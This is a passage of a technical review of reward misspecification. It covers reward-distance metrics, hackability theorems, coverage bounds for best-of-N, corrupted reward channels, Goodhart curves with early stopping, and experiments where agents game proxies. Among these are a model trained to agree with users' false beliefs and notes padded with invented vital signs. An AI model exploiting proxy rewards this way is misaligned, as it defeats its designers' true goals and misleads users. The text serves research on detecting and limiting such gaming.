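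R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″) ]

Here S′ is a state the agent can reach from s, and S″ is one it can reach from s′. The last term still includes the reward for moving from S′ to S″, which may be impossible. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that follow one another in a cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. All policies are equally good under both rewards, but the DARD distance between the rewards is positive, so DARD is not complete. Wulfe and colleagues gave no regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues were unsure whether DARD is sound.

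### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances on random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. In each of 192 environments, they generated 16 pairs of random rewards. They moved from one reward of each pair to the other in 16 steps, so that the comparisons included similar rewards as well as unrelated ones. This gave 49,152 pairs. For each pair, they computed the normalised regret of the optimal policies in both directions and averaged the two.

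The table gives the correlation between distance and regret when the same norm serves for normalising and for measuring the distance.

| Differences removed first | L2 norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| Shaping, by the EPIC formula | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| Shaping, by the DARD formula | 0.782 | 0.824 |
| Shaping and redistribution, by VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The L2 column contains EPIC and DARD in their original form. VAL did better than the EPIC formula in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms, so its advantage doesn't depend on a particular choice of norms. Normalising was essential, since no version of VAL without it had a correlation above 0.18.

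The choice of norm affected the correlation almost as much as the choice of formula. DARD reached a correlation of 0.861 with an L1 norm for scale and an L1 distance weighted by transition probabilities, slightly higher than VAL with the L2 norm. EPIC's correlation fell to 0.052 with an unsuitable pair of norms. The best result, 0.876, came from a variant of VAL that removes shaping but not redistribution, and so is not a STARC metric. This variant also used a weighted distance, which ignores impossible transitions and gives little weight to rare ones.

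The experiment's method of generating rewards probably favoured VAL. Each reward started as a separate random number for every combination of state, action and next state, so much of the difference between two rewards was variation over next states, which VAL averages away. A reward written by a person often depends on the next state in a more regular way, or not at all. The experiment also measured regret only for optimal policies, although the theorems concern the worst pair of policies.

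A second test used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. The theorems do not cover Reacher because they assume finite sets of states and actions, and Reacher's are continuous. Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance, on a scale from 0 to 2, from samples using VAL and the L2 norm.

| Reward compared with the original | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The original with random shaping | 0.90 |
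| The original plus a less important second target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The negative of the original | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the expected order, but the shaped reward's is 0.90 when the true distance is 0, and the negative's is 1.71 when the true distance is 2. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated values to noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute differences. That explains why the first estimate is too high, but not why the second is too low. Noise that is independent between the two rewards being compared would explain both errors, because it makes any two rewards look less related and pulls the distance towards √2, or about 1.41. Estimates like these can be used to rank several proxies, but not to show that one of them is close enough to be safe.

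*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025), a newer proposal, also addresses estimation. It starts from the fact that a data set usually contains few of the transitions that EPIC requires. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. The sampled version of EPIC divides by the number of transitions that should be present, so missing ones distort its averages. In a simulation with eight states and random shaping, EPIC's adjusted reward for one transition should have been the same every time. It was when all transitions were present, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third missing and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing.

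Their own distance, SRRD (sparsity resilient reward distance), averages over the transitions in the data and adds terms to cancel the remaining shaping. They report that it consistently outperforms EPIC and DARD when data are sparse, and they prove that the regret of the optimal policies goes to zero as the distance does. However, SRRD does not average each reward over next states, so it can still count a harmless redistribution of reward among those states as a difference.

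Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that VAL needs a value function for each reward, which in a large environment means training a neural network. They find this "somewhat contradictory", since the aim was to avoid the computation needed to train policies. Skalse and colleagues say their metrics take little computation. Computing VAL is easier than training a policy because it only requires evaluating one fixed policy, but that evaluation still takes many more samples than EPIC's averages.

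### Why almost every proxy reverses some pair of policies

These distances all measure the quality of a proxy by degrees, but reversing the order of a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable. In their paper on hackable rewards, Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

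Randomisation makes reversals hard to avoid. Suppose three loops have true returns of 10, 5 and 0 and proxy returns of 10, 6 and 0, so that the proxy ranks them correctly. A policy that takes the best loop with a probability of 55 per cent, and otherwise the worst, has a return of 5.5 under both rewards. The middle loop has a true return of 5 and a proxy return of 6, so the proxy wrongly ranks it above the randomised policy.

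The general proof relies on both returns being linear in the occupancy measure. Unless the two returns increase fastest in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If the set of policies allows small changes in every direction, it contains two policies that differ by such a change, however small the set is.

Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, therefore doesn't help. In the example, a policy that takes the middle loop 10 per cent of the time and the best loop otherwise loses 0.5 in true return and 0.4 in proxy return. A policy that takes the worst loop 4.5 per cent of the time and the best loop otherwise loses 0.45 in each. The proxy still puts these two policies in the wrong order, although both are close to the best.

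The theorem is consistent with the bounds on lost return because it proves only that a reversed pair exists, not how much return the reversal loses. Choosing the wrong one of the two nearly optimal policies lowers the return by 0.05. The worst reversal over all policies in this example lowers it by just under 1 out of a range of 10, and the STARC distance is 0.125 with the L1 norm. As the proxy approaches the true reward, reversed pairs remain until the two rankings match exactly, but the largest possible loss shrinks to zero. Completeness also implies that if the rankings differ, the worst loss is at least L · d times the range.

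With a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, a policy can no longer be changed slightly in every direction, so a proxy can generally differ from the true ranking without reversing any pair. Skalse and colleagues find such a proxy by gradually turning the true reward towards one that does reverse a pair. Just before the first reversal, the reward ties two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it reverses no pair. In the three-loop example, lowering the middle proxy return from 6 to 0 creates a tie with the worst loop and reverses no pair among the three fixed routes.

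This guarantee fails if the agent can randomise. Taking the best loop 10 per cent of the time and the worst loop otherwise has a higher proxy return than the middle loop (1 against 0) but a lower true return (1 against 5). Most learning algorithms randomise while they explore, so a guarantee for deterministic policies may not hold during training.

Even when the set of policies is finite, there may be few ways to simplify a reward function. Skalse and colleagues list every case for an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Of the 24 possible strict orders of these policies, only 12 arise from some reward function. In each of the 12, simplification can make exactly one pair of policies tie without making all four tie.

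They conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The first claim follows from the theorem, but the second does not, because a reversal may barely reduce the true return. Their definition, which they concede is arguably too strict, also counts a proxy as hackable if it overlooks behaviour with a high true return, even when the agent is very unlikely to find that behaviour. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a solution to climate change and reject it.

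One of their suggestions is to count a reversal only if the true returns differ by more than a chosen margin. The soundness inequality guarantees that the proxy correctly ranks any two policies whose true returns differ by more than a margin of U · d times the range, whether or not the policies randomise.

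## Errors that are small on average but large somewhere

Designers can rarely check a proxy in every state, so they usually measure its average error on a sample. A low average doesn't rule out a few very large errors, the case Abram Demski describes, and the uniform bound is of little use in that case.

### A third route worth nothing

Suppose the agent can also wait at the fork indefinitely. Waiting has a true reward of 0 per step, but a faulty sensor makes the proxy reward 1.01. The MDP has 1,000 state-action pairs: the two turnings, the two loops, waiting, and 995 side roads that have zero reward. The proxy is exactly correct for every pair except waiting.

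Waiting forever has a proxy return of 1.01/(1 − 0.9) = 10.1, while going left has 10. The proxy's optimal policy therefore waits forever and loses all 10 units of true return, so its normalised regret is 1. Yet the average error over the 1,000 pairs is 1.01/1,000, or about 0.001. In the original two-route example, the average error was six times as large, but the agent lost only 0.1.

If every pair had an error of about 0.001 instead, the average would be the same but the agent would still go left, because no uniform error below 0.005 can change its route. Testing is also likely to miss the problem, since a tester who draws 100 pairs at random has a 90 per cent chance of not drawing the one with the large error.

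### The coverage bound

A bound based on average error has to include how often each policy visits the places where the error is large. Let ν be the distribution of state-action pairs under which the designer measures the error e, and let ε be the average size of e under ν. Multiplying a policy's occupancy measure by 1 − γ makes its entries add up to 1. Call the result w(s,a), the normalised occupancy. The policy's true and proxy returns then differ by at most

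Σ w(s,a)·|e(s,a)| / (1 − γ) = Σ [w(s,a)/ν(s,a)]·ν(s,a)·|e(s,a)| / (1 − γ) ≤ Cε/(1 − γ)

where C is the largest value of the ratio w/ν. As in the uniform bound, the regret is at most the sum of two such differences, one for the truly optimal policy and one for the proxy's optimal policy:

regret ≤ (C₁ + C₂)ε/(1 − γ)

The coverage coefficients C₁ and C₂ measure how much more often each policy visits some state-action pair than the designer's sample does. Neither can be below 1, because w and ν both add up to 1.

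In the example, ν gives every pair a weight of 0.001. The policy that goes left has 90 per cent of its normalised occupancy in the left loop, so C₁ = 0.9/0.001 = 900. The policy that waits has all of its occupancy on one pair, so C₂ = 1,000. The bound is 1,900 × 0.00101 × 10, or about 19.2, almost twice the largest possible loss. The C₁ term is slack because the proxy has no error on the left route. The C₂ term alone is 10.1, close to the agent's actual loss of 10.

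Data that rarely include waiting lower the measured average error without improving the bound. If the designer samples from careful drivers who wait on one step in 100,000, the average error falls to about 0.00001, but C₂ rises to 100,000, so their product stays the same. If the drivers never wait, the measured error is zero and C₂ is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Researchers often treat a language model's whole answer to a prompt as a single choice and measure a reward model by its mean squared error on a base model's answers. For this setting, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a less strict measure of coverage that depends on the average probability ratio instead of the largest. The reward model's average error on a new policy's answers is at most √(Cε²), where ε² is the mean squared error and C is the new policy's probability of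 an answer divided by the base model's, averaged over the new policy's answers. If the new policy gives one answer 1 per cent of the time, the base model gives it once in a million times, and the two otherwise behave alike, the largest ratio is 10,000 but the average is only about 101.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no method of selecting answers can avoid this dependence on coverage. For any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value that the base model allows, there is a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error ε², and a better policy with coverage at most C, for which the method falls short of the better policy by at least ¼√(Cε²). With a typical error ε of 0.01 and a coverage C of 10,000, the shortfall is at least 0.25. They also give a method whose loss is never more than a constant multiple of √(Cε²).

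They mainly study best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest proxy reward. This makes any answer at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample, and the part of their bound that comes from reward errors grows as √(Nε²). If the answer with the highest proxy reward is a bad one that the base model writes one time in a thousand, best-of-10 returns it about 1 per cent of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63 per cent.

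### Proxies that leave something out

Large local errors don't require a faulty sensor. They can also arise when a designer leaves out something that matters, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model has no MDP. An optimiser gradually changes the state of the world, which consists of L numerical attributes, under these assumptions:

- True utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
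- The attributes compete for a limited resource. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy is continuous, rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows, or upwards without limit.

Their theorem also requires compactness, meaning that for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set when the floors are ignored. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or bad state. Then for any such proxy and any level u, however low, optimisation eventually brings true utility down to u or below if any one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

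The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among the feasible states with utility of at least u. Such a state exists by compactness. The omitted attribute can be lowered slightly from there because its floor is low enough. Spending the freed resource on an attribute the proxy counts then raises the proxy value, so the proxy's optimum must have utility below u.

In a small example, x and y measure how far a website's advertising revenue and its users' well-being have moved from today's levels. The constraint is x + y ≤ 0, true utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, and the proxy counts only x. Today's utility is −2, the highest the constraint allows. The optimiser raises x and lowers y until y reaches its floor. Utility ends at −3.1 if the floor is −1, at −20 if it is −3, and at −148 if it is −5.

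The result depends on compactness. If utility were x + y, the optimiser could exchange well-being for revenue forever and utility would stay at 0, so omitting y would do no harm. The feasible states with x + y ≥ 0 would then form an infinite line, which is not compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds when the benefit of each attribute, relative to its cost, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that benefits and costs add up across attributes and marginal costs stay above some positive minimum. Such diminishing returns are common, so the condition is plausible. The assumption that everything competes for one resource is more questionable, because an optimiser gains nothing by reducing an omitted attribute that uses none of that resource.

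The floor on each attribute's value determines how bad the outcome can be. In the paper's example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, none can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Utility starts at 16. If the two counted attributes rise together while the other two fall together, utility climbs to 20 and then drops to 14.1, modestly below where it started.

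If the designer of such a proxy fixes the omitted attributes at today's values, the proxy equals true utility in every state where those attributes haven't changed. Data from before the optimisation may therefore show no error, even though the optimiser is moving towards states the data do not cover. For the same reason, the proxy is safe if the optimiser can hold the omitted attributes constant. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the proxy with one that counts whatever they currently value most relative to the resources it requires. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this raises utility as long as the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene.

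### A corrupted reward channel

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that observe the wrong reward in some states because of a broken sensor, a software bug or tampering. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon to hit the same targets and lost every race. They consider assuming that the observed reward is never wrong by more than some small ε, but all the examples in their introduction violate that assumption.

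"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (Everitt et al., 2017) includes a "no free lunch" theorem for the case where nothing is known about the corruption. If the true reward function can be any function with values between 0 and 1, and the corruption can follow any pattern, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with its mirror image. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 per step for standing in the shower and 0.2 for baking cakes. These numbers may be correct, or the reward channel may turn every true reward r into 1 − r, in which case the shower is worth 0 and baking is worth 0.8. The robot observes the same numbers either way, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 per step whatever it does. Compared with the better choice, showering loses 0.8 per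 step if the rewards are reversed, and baking loses the same amount if they are correct. Choosing by coin toss loses 0.4 on average in either case, half the worst loss.

Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough to restore a guarantee. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Under these assumptions, a standard agent still loses 0.99 reward per step in the long run in some environments where 100 states could be corrupt and only two are. The agent settles in the state that looks best, but corruption can make the worst state look best and the best state look worst. A Bayesian agent that knows about the corruption and maximises expected true reward can lose just as much, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt.

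What helps is information about a state's reward that comes from somewhere else. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, so nothing contradicts a faulty reading there. Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* if the agent can also learn about one state's reward while in another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful. The agent can work out the entire true reward function if, for every state, at least one of these conditions holds:

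- It can observe the state's reward from a place known to be free of corruption.
- It can observe the state's reward from more than 2q places. At most q of the reports are wrong, so the majority is right.

With two corrupt states, five observation points are enough for the agent's average regret to go to zero. This assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the information. If a supervisor misjudged showering in the same way everywhere, all five reports would be corrupt and the majority vote would be wrong.

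An agent without such cross-checks can still limit its losses by spreading its choice over many states. Everitt and colleagues define a quantilising agent, which picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold and then stays there. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, a threshold of about 0.97 gives the best bound on expected loss. Under their assumption that high rewards are common, at least 3.2 per cent of states reach this threshold, so the agent is at most about 32 times as likely to end up in any given state as an agent choosing uniformly among all states. At most 3.2 per cent of the states it chooses from are corrupt, and its expected loss is at most about 0.06 per step.

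In their test on a small grid, one corrupt tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but actually gave 0, and four other tiles gave 0.9. Q-learning obtained an average true reward of 0.009 per step, and the quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 obtained 0.77, though with large differences between runs. When only one tile gave 0.9, the quantilising agent's average fell to 0.05.

### Are these errors small at all?

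One can object that the error in the third-route example was never small. The proxy is wrong by 1.01 at every step where the agent ends up. The average error is only 0.001 because the proxy is right on the other 999 pairs.

The mathematics supports this objection. If half the designer's sample comes from the truly optimal policy and half from the proxy's optimal policy, neither coverage coefficient can exceed 2, and the regret is at most 4ε/(1 − γ), so a small average error on this sample guarantees a small loss. In the example, the average error would be about 0.5, which is large enough to show that the proxy is a bad one.

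Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to average squared error for a different reason, because it, like uniform error, counts a harmless change of scale as an error. They instead measure how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two typical answers is better. They also replace expected reward with the win rate, the probability that a policy's answer has a higher true reward than one from the base model, with ties counting half. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Block, who also worked on the earlier paper with Huang, now attributes that paper's less favourable conclusion about best-of-N to its assumptions.

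Sriraman and Block's change of measure affects which method is best but does not remove the problem of coverage. Suppose a base policy at the fork waits once in a thousand times and otherwise chooses left or right equally often. The proxy and the true reward then disagree on only 0.2 per cent of comparisons, yet switching from going left to waiting lowers the true win rate from 75 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Their bound on the loss grows with N times the disagreement rate, and they confirm that a large N still leads to reward hacking. The win rate also doesn't measure how bad an answer is. If waiting gave the agent a reward of −1,000 per step instead of zero, the win rate would be the same.

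A win rate measured by the proxy is no evidence of safety. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that best-of-N beats the base model in N/(N + 1) of such comparisons, or 99 per cent for N = 99, even while its true regret grows with N. In the fork example, waiting would score higher on the proxy in 99.95 per cent of comparisons.

The right average is hard to use in practice because it depends on a policy that training has not yet found. Designers can measure the error again as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does something similar by repeatedly retraining the reward model, with more weight on examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The weights are the same kind of ratio as in the coverage bound, and they can't supply information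 about answers that are missing from the data.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) choose a better sample before the final training. They consider every policy that training might produce if the proxy is wrong by no more than a stated amount. For each answer, they find the highest probability that any of these policies gives it, then sample answers in proportion to those maxima, a distribution they call the envelope. A theorem of Shtarkov shows that no other distribution has a smaller worst-case coverage coefficient.

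If the three routes are the only candidates at the fork, the maxima are 0.1 and 0.9 for the left route, 0.1 and 0.9 for the right, and 1 for waiting. They add up to 3, so a third of the sample goes to waiting and no coverage coefficient exceeds 3. Ten labels drawn from the envelope would miss the faulty pair less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for ten labels drawn uniformly.

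Their regret bound applies to training that penalises departures from the base model, a penalty that limits the damage only if extreme errors are rare enough:

regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var(e)

Here β is the optimisation pressure, Var(e) is the variance of the remaining error under the labelling distribution, and C is the largest ratio between that distribution and any policy on a path from the trained one to the ideal one. The variance leaves out any constant error, which is harmless. Regret here includes the penalty as well as the true reward.

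In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and a judge rewarded it for agreeing with the user. Optimising against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent. Dandapanthula and colleagues then corrected the judge's scores on labelled answers. Labelling 256 answers drawn from the base model left the error rate above 33 per cent, while labelling 256 drawn from the envelope reduced it to 2.1 per cent. Labelling every answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model. Each label corrected only one answer, so a judge that could generalise from one mistake to similar ones might need far fewer labels.

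A more realistic test used clinical notes written from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded notes for being complete, even when they included invented vital signs. Dandapanthula and colleagues used eight labelled notes to revise the judge's instructions and then trained the model against the revised judge. When the eight notes came from the base model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent. When they came from the envelope, it fell to 1.0 per cent. A stronger language model supplied the labels and the final quality scores in place of physicians, so the result depends on that model's reliability.

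The envelope also requires a limit on how far the proxy can be from the true reward, and Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that designers typically can't verify such a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field's statistical foundations, still lists the conditions under which optimising a proxy remains safe among the most important open problems.

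## What happens as an imperfect reward is optimised harder

Training moves a policy towards the proxy's optimum in many small steps. In the best-known form of Goodhart's law, the true return rises at first, while the proxy is still a useful guide, and then falls. Karwowski and colleagues explain this curve using the polytope of occupancy measures, on which the true and proxy returns are both linear.

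### Why the true return can rise and then fall

A linear function on a polytope increases fastest in one fixed direction. That direction is the reward vector minus the part that no change of policy can affect, which is exactly the part that potential shaping can add. The projected angle θ is the angle between what remains of the true reward and what remains of the proxy. It agrees with a STARC distance up to constant factors.

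Steepest ascent starts from a policy inside the polytope, such as one that acts at random, and moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. At first it follows a straight line along the projected proxy. If θ is below 90 degrees, the true return also rises along this line, in proportion to cos θ. The line ends at a face of the polytope, where the frequency of some action has reached zero and cannot go lower, so the path turns to follow the face. The proxy return still rises, but the true return falls if the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward.

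Karwowski and colleagues illustrate this with an MDP of two states, S₀ and S₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state.

| Reward | a₀ in S₀ | a₁ in S₀ | a₀ in S₁ | a₁ in S₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.170 | 0.228 | 0.538 | 0.064 |
| Near proxy | 0.248 | 0.196 | 0.467 | 0.089 |
| Far proxy | 0.325 | 0.165 | 0.396 | 0.114 |

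On one reading of the paper's diagram, a₀ leaves the agent in its current state with probability 0.9. Action a₁ leads from S₀ to either state with equal probability, and from S₁ to S₀ with probability 0.8. The near proxy is then 16 degrees from the true reward and the far proxy 40 degrees. (The paper's text reverses the order of these distances, but the near proxy is almost exactly the average of the other two rewards, so it must be the closer one.)

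The polytope is a flat shape with four corners, one for each deterministic policy.

| Action in S₀, action in S₁ | True return | Near proxy | Far proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₀ | 4.70 | 4.08 | 3.45 |
| a₀, a₀ | 3.54 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| a₁, a₁ | 1.63 | 1.54 | 1.45 |
| a₀, a₁ | 1.54 | 2.24 | 2.93 |

On the edge joining the two corners with the highest true returns, the agent always takes a₀ in S₁, and only its behaviour in S₀ varies. The random policy lies inside the shape, with a true return of 2.41. Optimising the far proxy moves the policy straight to the edge and raises the true return to 3.70. The policy then moves along the edge towards the corner where the agent always takes a₀, which raises the far proxy's return by only 0.02 but lowers the true return to 3.54.

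The near proxy's path reaches the same edge at a true return of 4.10, turns the other way and ends at the true optimum of 4.70. When Karwowski and colleagues trained on these rewards and gradually increased the optimisation pressure, the true return under the far proxy likewise peaked and then fell.

After a bend, the true return can fall along the face only if θ is larger than φ, the angle between the projected proxy and the perpendicular to the face. In the example, φ is about 6 degrees for the far proxy, well below its θ of 40 degrees. For the near proxy, φ is 18 degrees and θ is 16 degrees, so the true return cannot fall.

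The angle φ never increases from one face to the next. If a later stretch of the path were steeper than the one before it, a direct path across both would have been steeper than the earlier stretch, and steepest ascent would have taken it. As training continues, progressively smaller errors in the proxy's direction are therefore enough to make the true return fall.

### How often the true return falls

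To estimate how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small MDPs of several kinds:

- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells
- grids of up to 9 by 9 with a cliff, where an agent next to the edge may slip
- MDPs with random transition probabilities and 2 to 512 states
- trees with two branches at each node and a depth of 2 to 9

They also varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 and set between 10 and 90 per cent of the reward entries to zero. For each environment they drew two random rewards, R₀ and R₁, and treated R₀ as the true one. The proxies were mixtures, (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁, with ten values of t between 0 and 1. They then increased the optimisation pressure, either by gradually withdrawing a bonus for acting randomly or by making the agent favour actions with high Q-values more and more strongly.

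The normalised drop height measures harm as the highest true return at any optimisation pressure minus the true return at full pressure, divided by the difference in true return between the best and worst policies. It was above zero in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases.

There was no drop in about four out of five cases. The drops that did occur were usually small, since their sizes followed a roughly exponential distribution. The percentage depends on how the rewards were made. Two random vectors with many entries are usually close to perpendicular, so mixing them gives a wide range of angles, but nobody knows whether the proxies people write have a similar range. A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' blog post about the paper calls uniformly random rewards "an extremely dubious assumption".

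A proxy can be harmful even when optimising it causes no drop in the true return, because the true return can rise steadily and still end far below its maximum. In the two-state example, the far proxy's drop is only 0.05 of the range, while its normalised regret is 0.37. Most of that regret arises because optimisation never approaches the best corner, and the drop height doesn't include this part of the loss.

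In further experiments on random MDPs, Karwowski and colleagues varied one property at a time. More distant proxies had larger drops (a correlation of 0.29) and tended to reach their peak at lower optimisation pressure. Agents with a higher discount factor also had slightly larger drops, with the fitted average rising from 0.003 at γ = 0 to 0.010 at γ = 1. The number of states made no detectable difference.

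### Stopping before the fall

The designer sees only the proxy return, so the peak in the true return is invisible. But a designer who knows an upper limit θ on the projected angle can tell when a fall becomes possible. Suppose training is about to move from policy π to policy π′, with occupancy measures η and η′. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some reward within an angle θ of the proxy ranks π above π′ exactly when

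[Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π)] / ‖η′ − η‖ < sin θ · ‖MR̂‖

As before, R̂ is the proxy and Ĵ its return. M is the projection that removes the irrelevant part of a reward, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance moved. Its maximum over all directions is ‖MR̂‖, and dividing by that maximum gives the cosine of the angle between the move and the proxy. When this cosine is below sin θ, the angle is more than 90 − θ degrees. If the true reward lies θ degrees from the proxy, on the side away from the move, then it is more than 90 degrees from the move, and the true return falls.

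The early-stopping rule is to stop at the first step that satisfies the inequality. Up to that point, no reward within the angle θ has lost any return. If the gain per unit of distance only ever decreases, as it does in steepest ascent, later steps cannot become safe again. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that this is the stopping point with the best worst-case true return on the path, when all the candidate rewards have the same length. (The loop in their pseudocode has the comparison the wrong way round. Training should continue while the gain is at least sin θ · ‖MR̂‖.)

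In the two-state example, the far proxy gains 0.222 per unit of distance on the straight stretch and 0.024 along the edge. With θ at 40 degrees the threshold is 0.143, so training stops when it reaches the edge, where the true return peaks. A designer who wrongly believed that θ was at most 5 degrees would use a threshold of 0.019 and keep training as the true return fell. An overcautious limit can also lower the true return. The near proxy gains 0.082 per unit along the edge, which is above the threshold for a θ of 16 degrees, so training should continue. A designer who knew only that θ was below 20 degrees would stop at a true return of 4.10 and miss the optimum of 4.70.

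In the experiments, the rule eliminated every drop, but it usually yielded less true reward than optimising the proxy fully. The ranges below cover both ways of applying optimisation pressure.

| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Plain grids | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
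| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

These losses are large for a method that protects against a fairly uncommon and mostly small drop. Even in runs with a drop, early stopping broke even, according to the fitted line, only when the drop exceeded about a fifth of the range of returns. The experiments also gave the rule the correct angle. If the assumed angle is too small, the true return may fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop matters more than good performance.

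Early stopping chooses among the policies on one training path. To find the best worst-case policy overall, Karwowski and colleagues derive an objective that any optimiser can maximise directly:

Ĵ(π) − κ · ‖η‖ · sin(angle between η and R̂), with κ = tan θ · ‖MR̂‖

The subtracted term penalises the part of the occupancy measure that is perpendicular to the proxy, because a true reward that differs from the proxy could assign that part a negative value. The penalty is zero when θ is zero and grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees. The worst case is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave, so any local maximum over the polytope is also a global maximum.

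They also bound the regret of stopping after n steps. For rewards scaled to length 1,

J(π*) − J(πₙ) ≤ diameter − ‖ηₙ − η₀‖ · cos θ

The diameter is the largest distance between any two occupancy measures, so it limits the total return that could be gained. The other term is the return already gained by moving from η₀ to ηₙ. In the two-state example, the bound at the edge is 2.75 and the actual regret is 1.00, both converted back to the original scale. The gain term is exact only on the straight first stretch. After a bend, it can overstate the progress made, so the argument for the bound is weaker there.

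These results are difficult to apply to a large system. The stopping rule needs occupancy measures, which are difficult to estimate, and a limit on θ. Setting that limit requires checking the proxy against judgements of the true reward that are hard to obtain. The angle also gives every state and action equal weight, however rarely an agent encounters them, so two rewards can agree on everything the current policy does and still be far apart in angle. In the discussion of the blog post, one of the researchers accepts that many familiar examples of Goodhart's law are of this kind, and considers the results most useful for training that keeps re-estimating the distance as the policy changes. The paper sketches such a procedure, which collects better information about the reward whenever the stopping rule is about to trigger.

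Another commenter doubts that the geometry applies to language models, because their training is "probably extremely dissimilar" from steepest ascent on occupancy measures. A model's weights affect its behaviour in many states at once, so an update cannot freely move the occupancy measure in the steepest direction.

### Agents that become more capable

Before this theory existed, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how the true reward changes as agents get better at optimising a proxy. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, and scored them on the true reward.

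With five of the nine proxies, larger networks obtained a lower true reward. In four of those cases the fall was abrupt, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic task, for example, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let a self-driving car merge onto a motorway, slightly slowing the cars already there. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the passengers on the slip road were stuck and the average commute lengthened.

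The kind of error made a difference. Four proxies included the right considerations with the wrong weights, and only one of these led to a lower true reward in larger networks. The other five measured something different from the true goal, or measured that goal in only part of the environment, and four of these led to a lower true reward. This fits Langlois's distinction between errors in how much to value something and errors in what to value, but nine proxies are too few to establish a general rule.

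Increasing capability in ways other than enlarging the network could also lower the true reward. Training for longer on a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. This result was the closest match to the curve predicted from the geometry. In the traffic task, letting the agent control acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More testing for infections, which gives the COVID agent better information, had a similar but weaker effect.

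The true reward could fall even when it was highly correlated with the proxy. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found it was positive in most of the tasks where the true reward fell. The correlation was lower for fully trained policies than for policies early in training, but still high.

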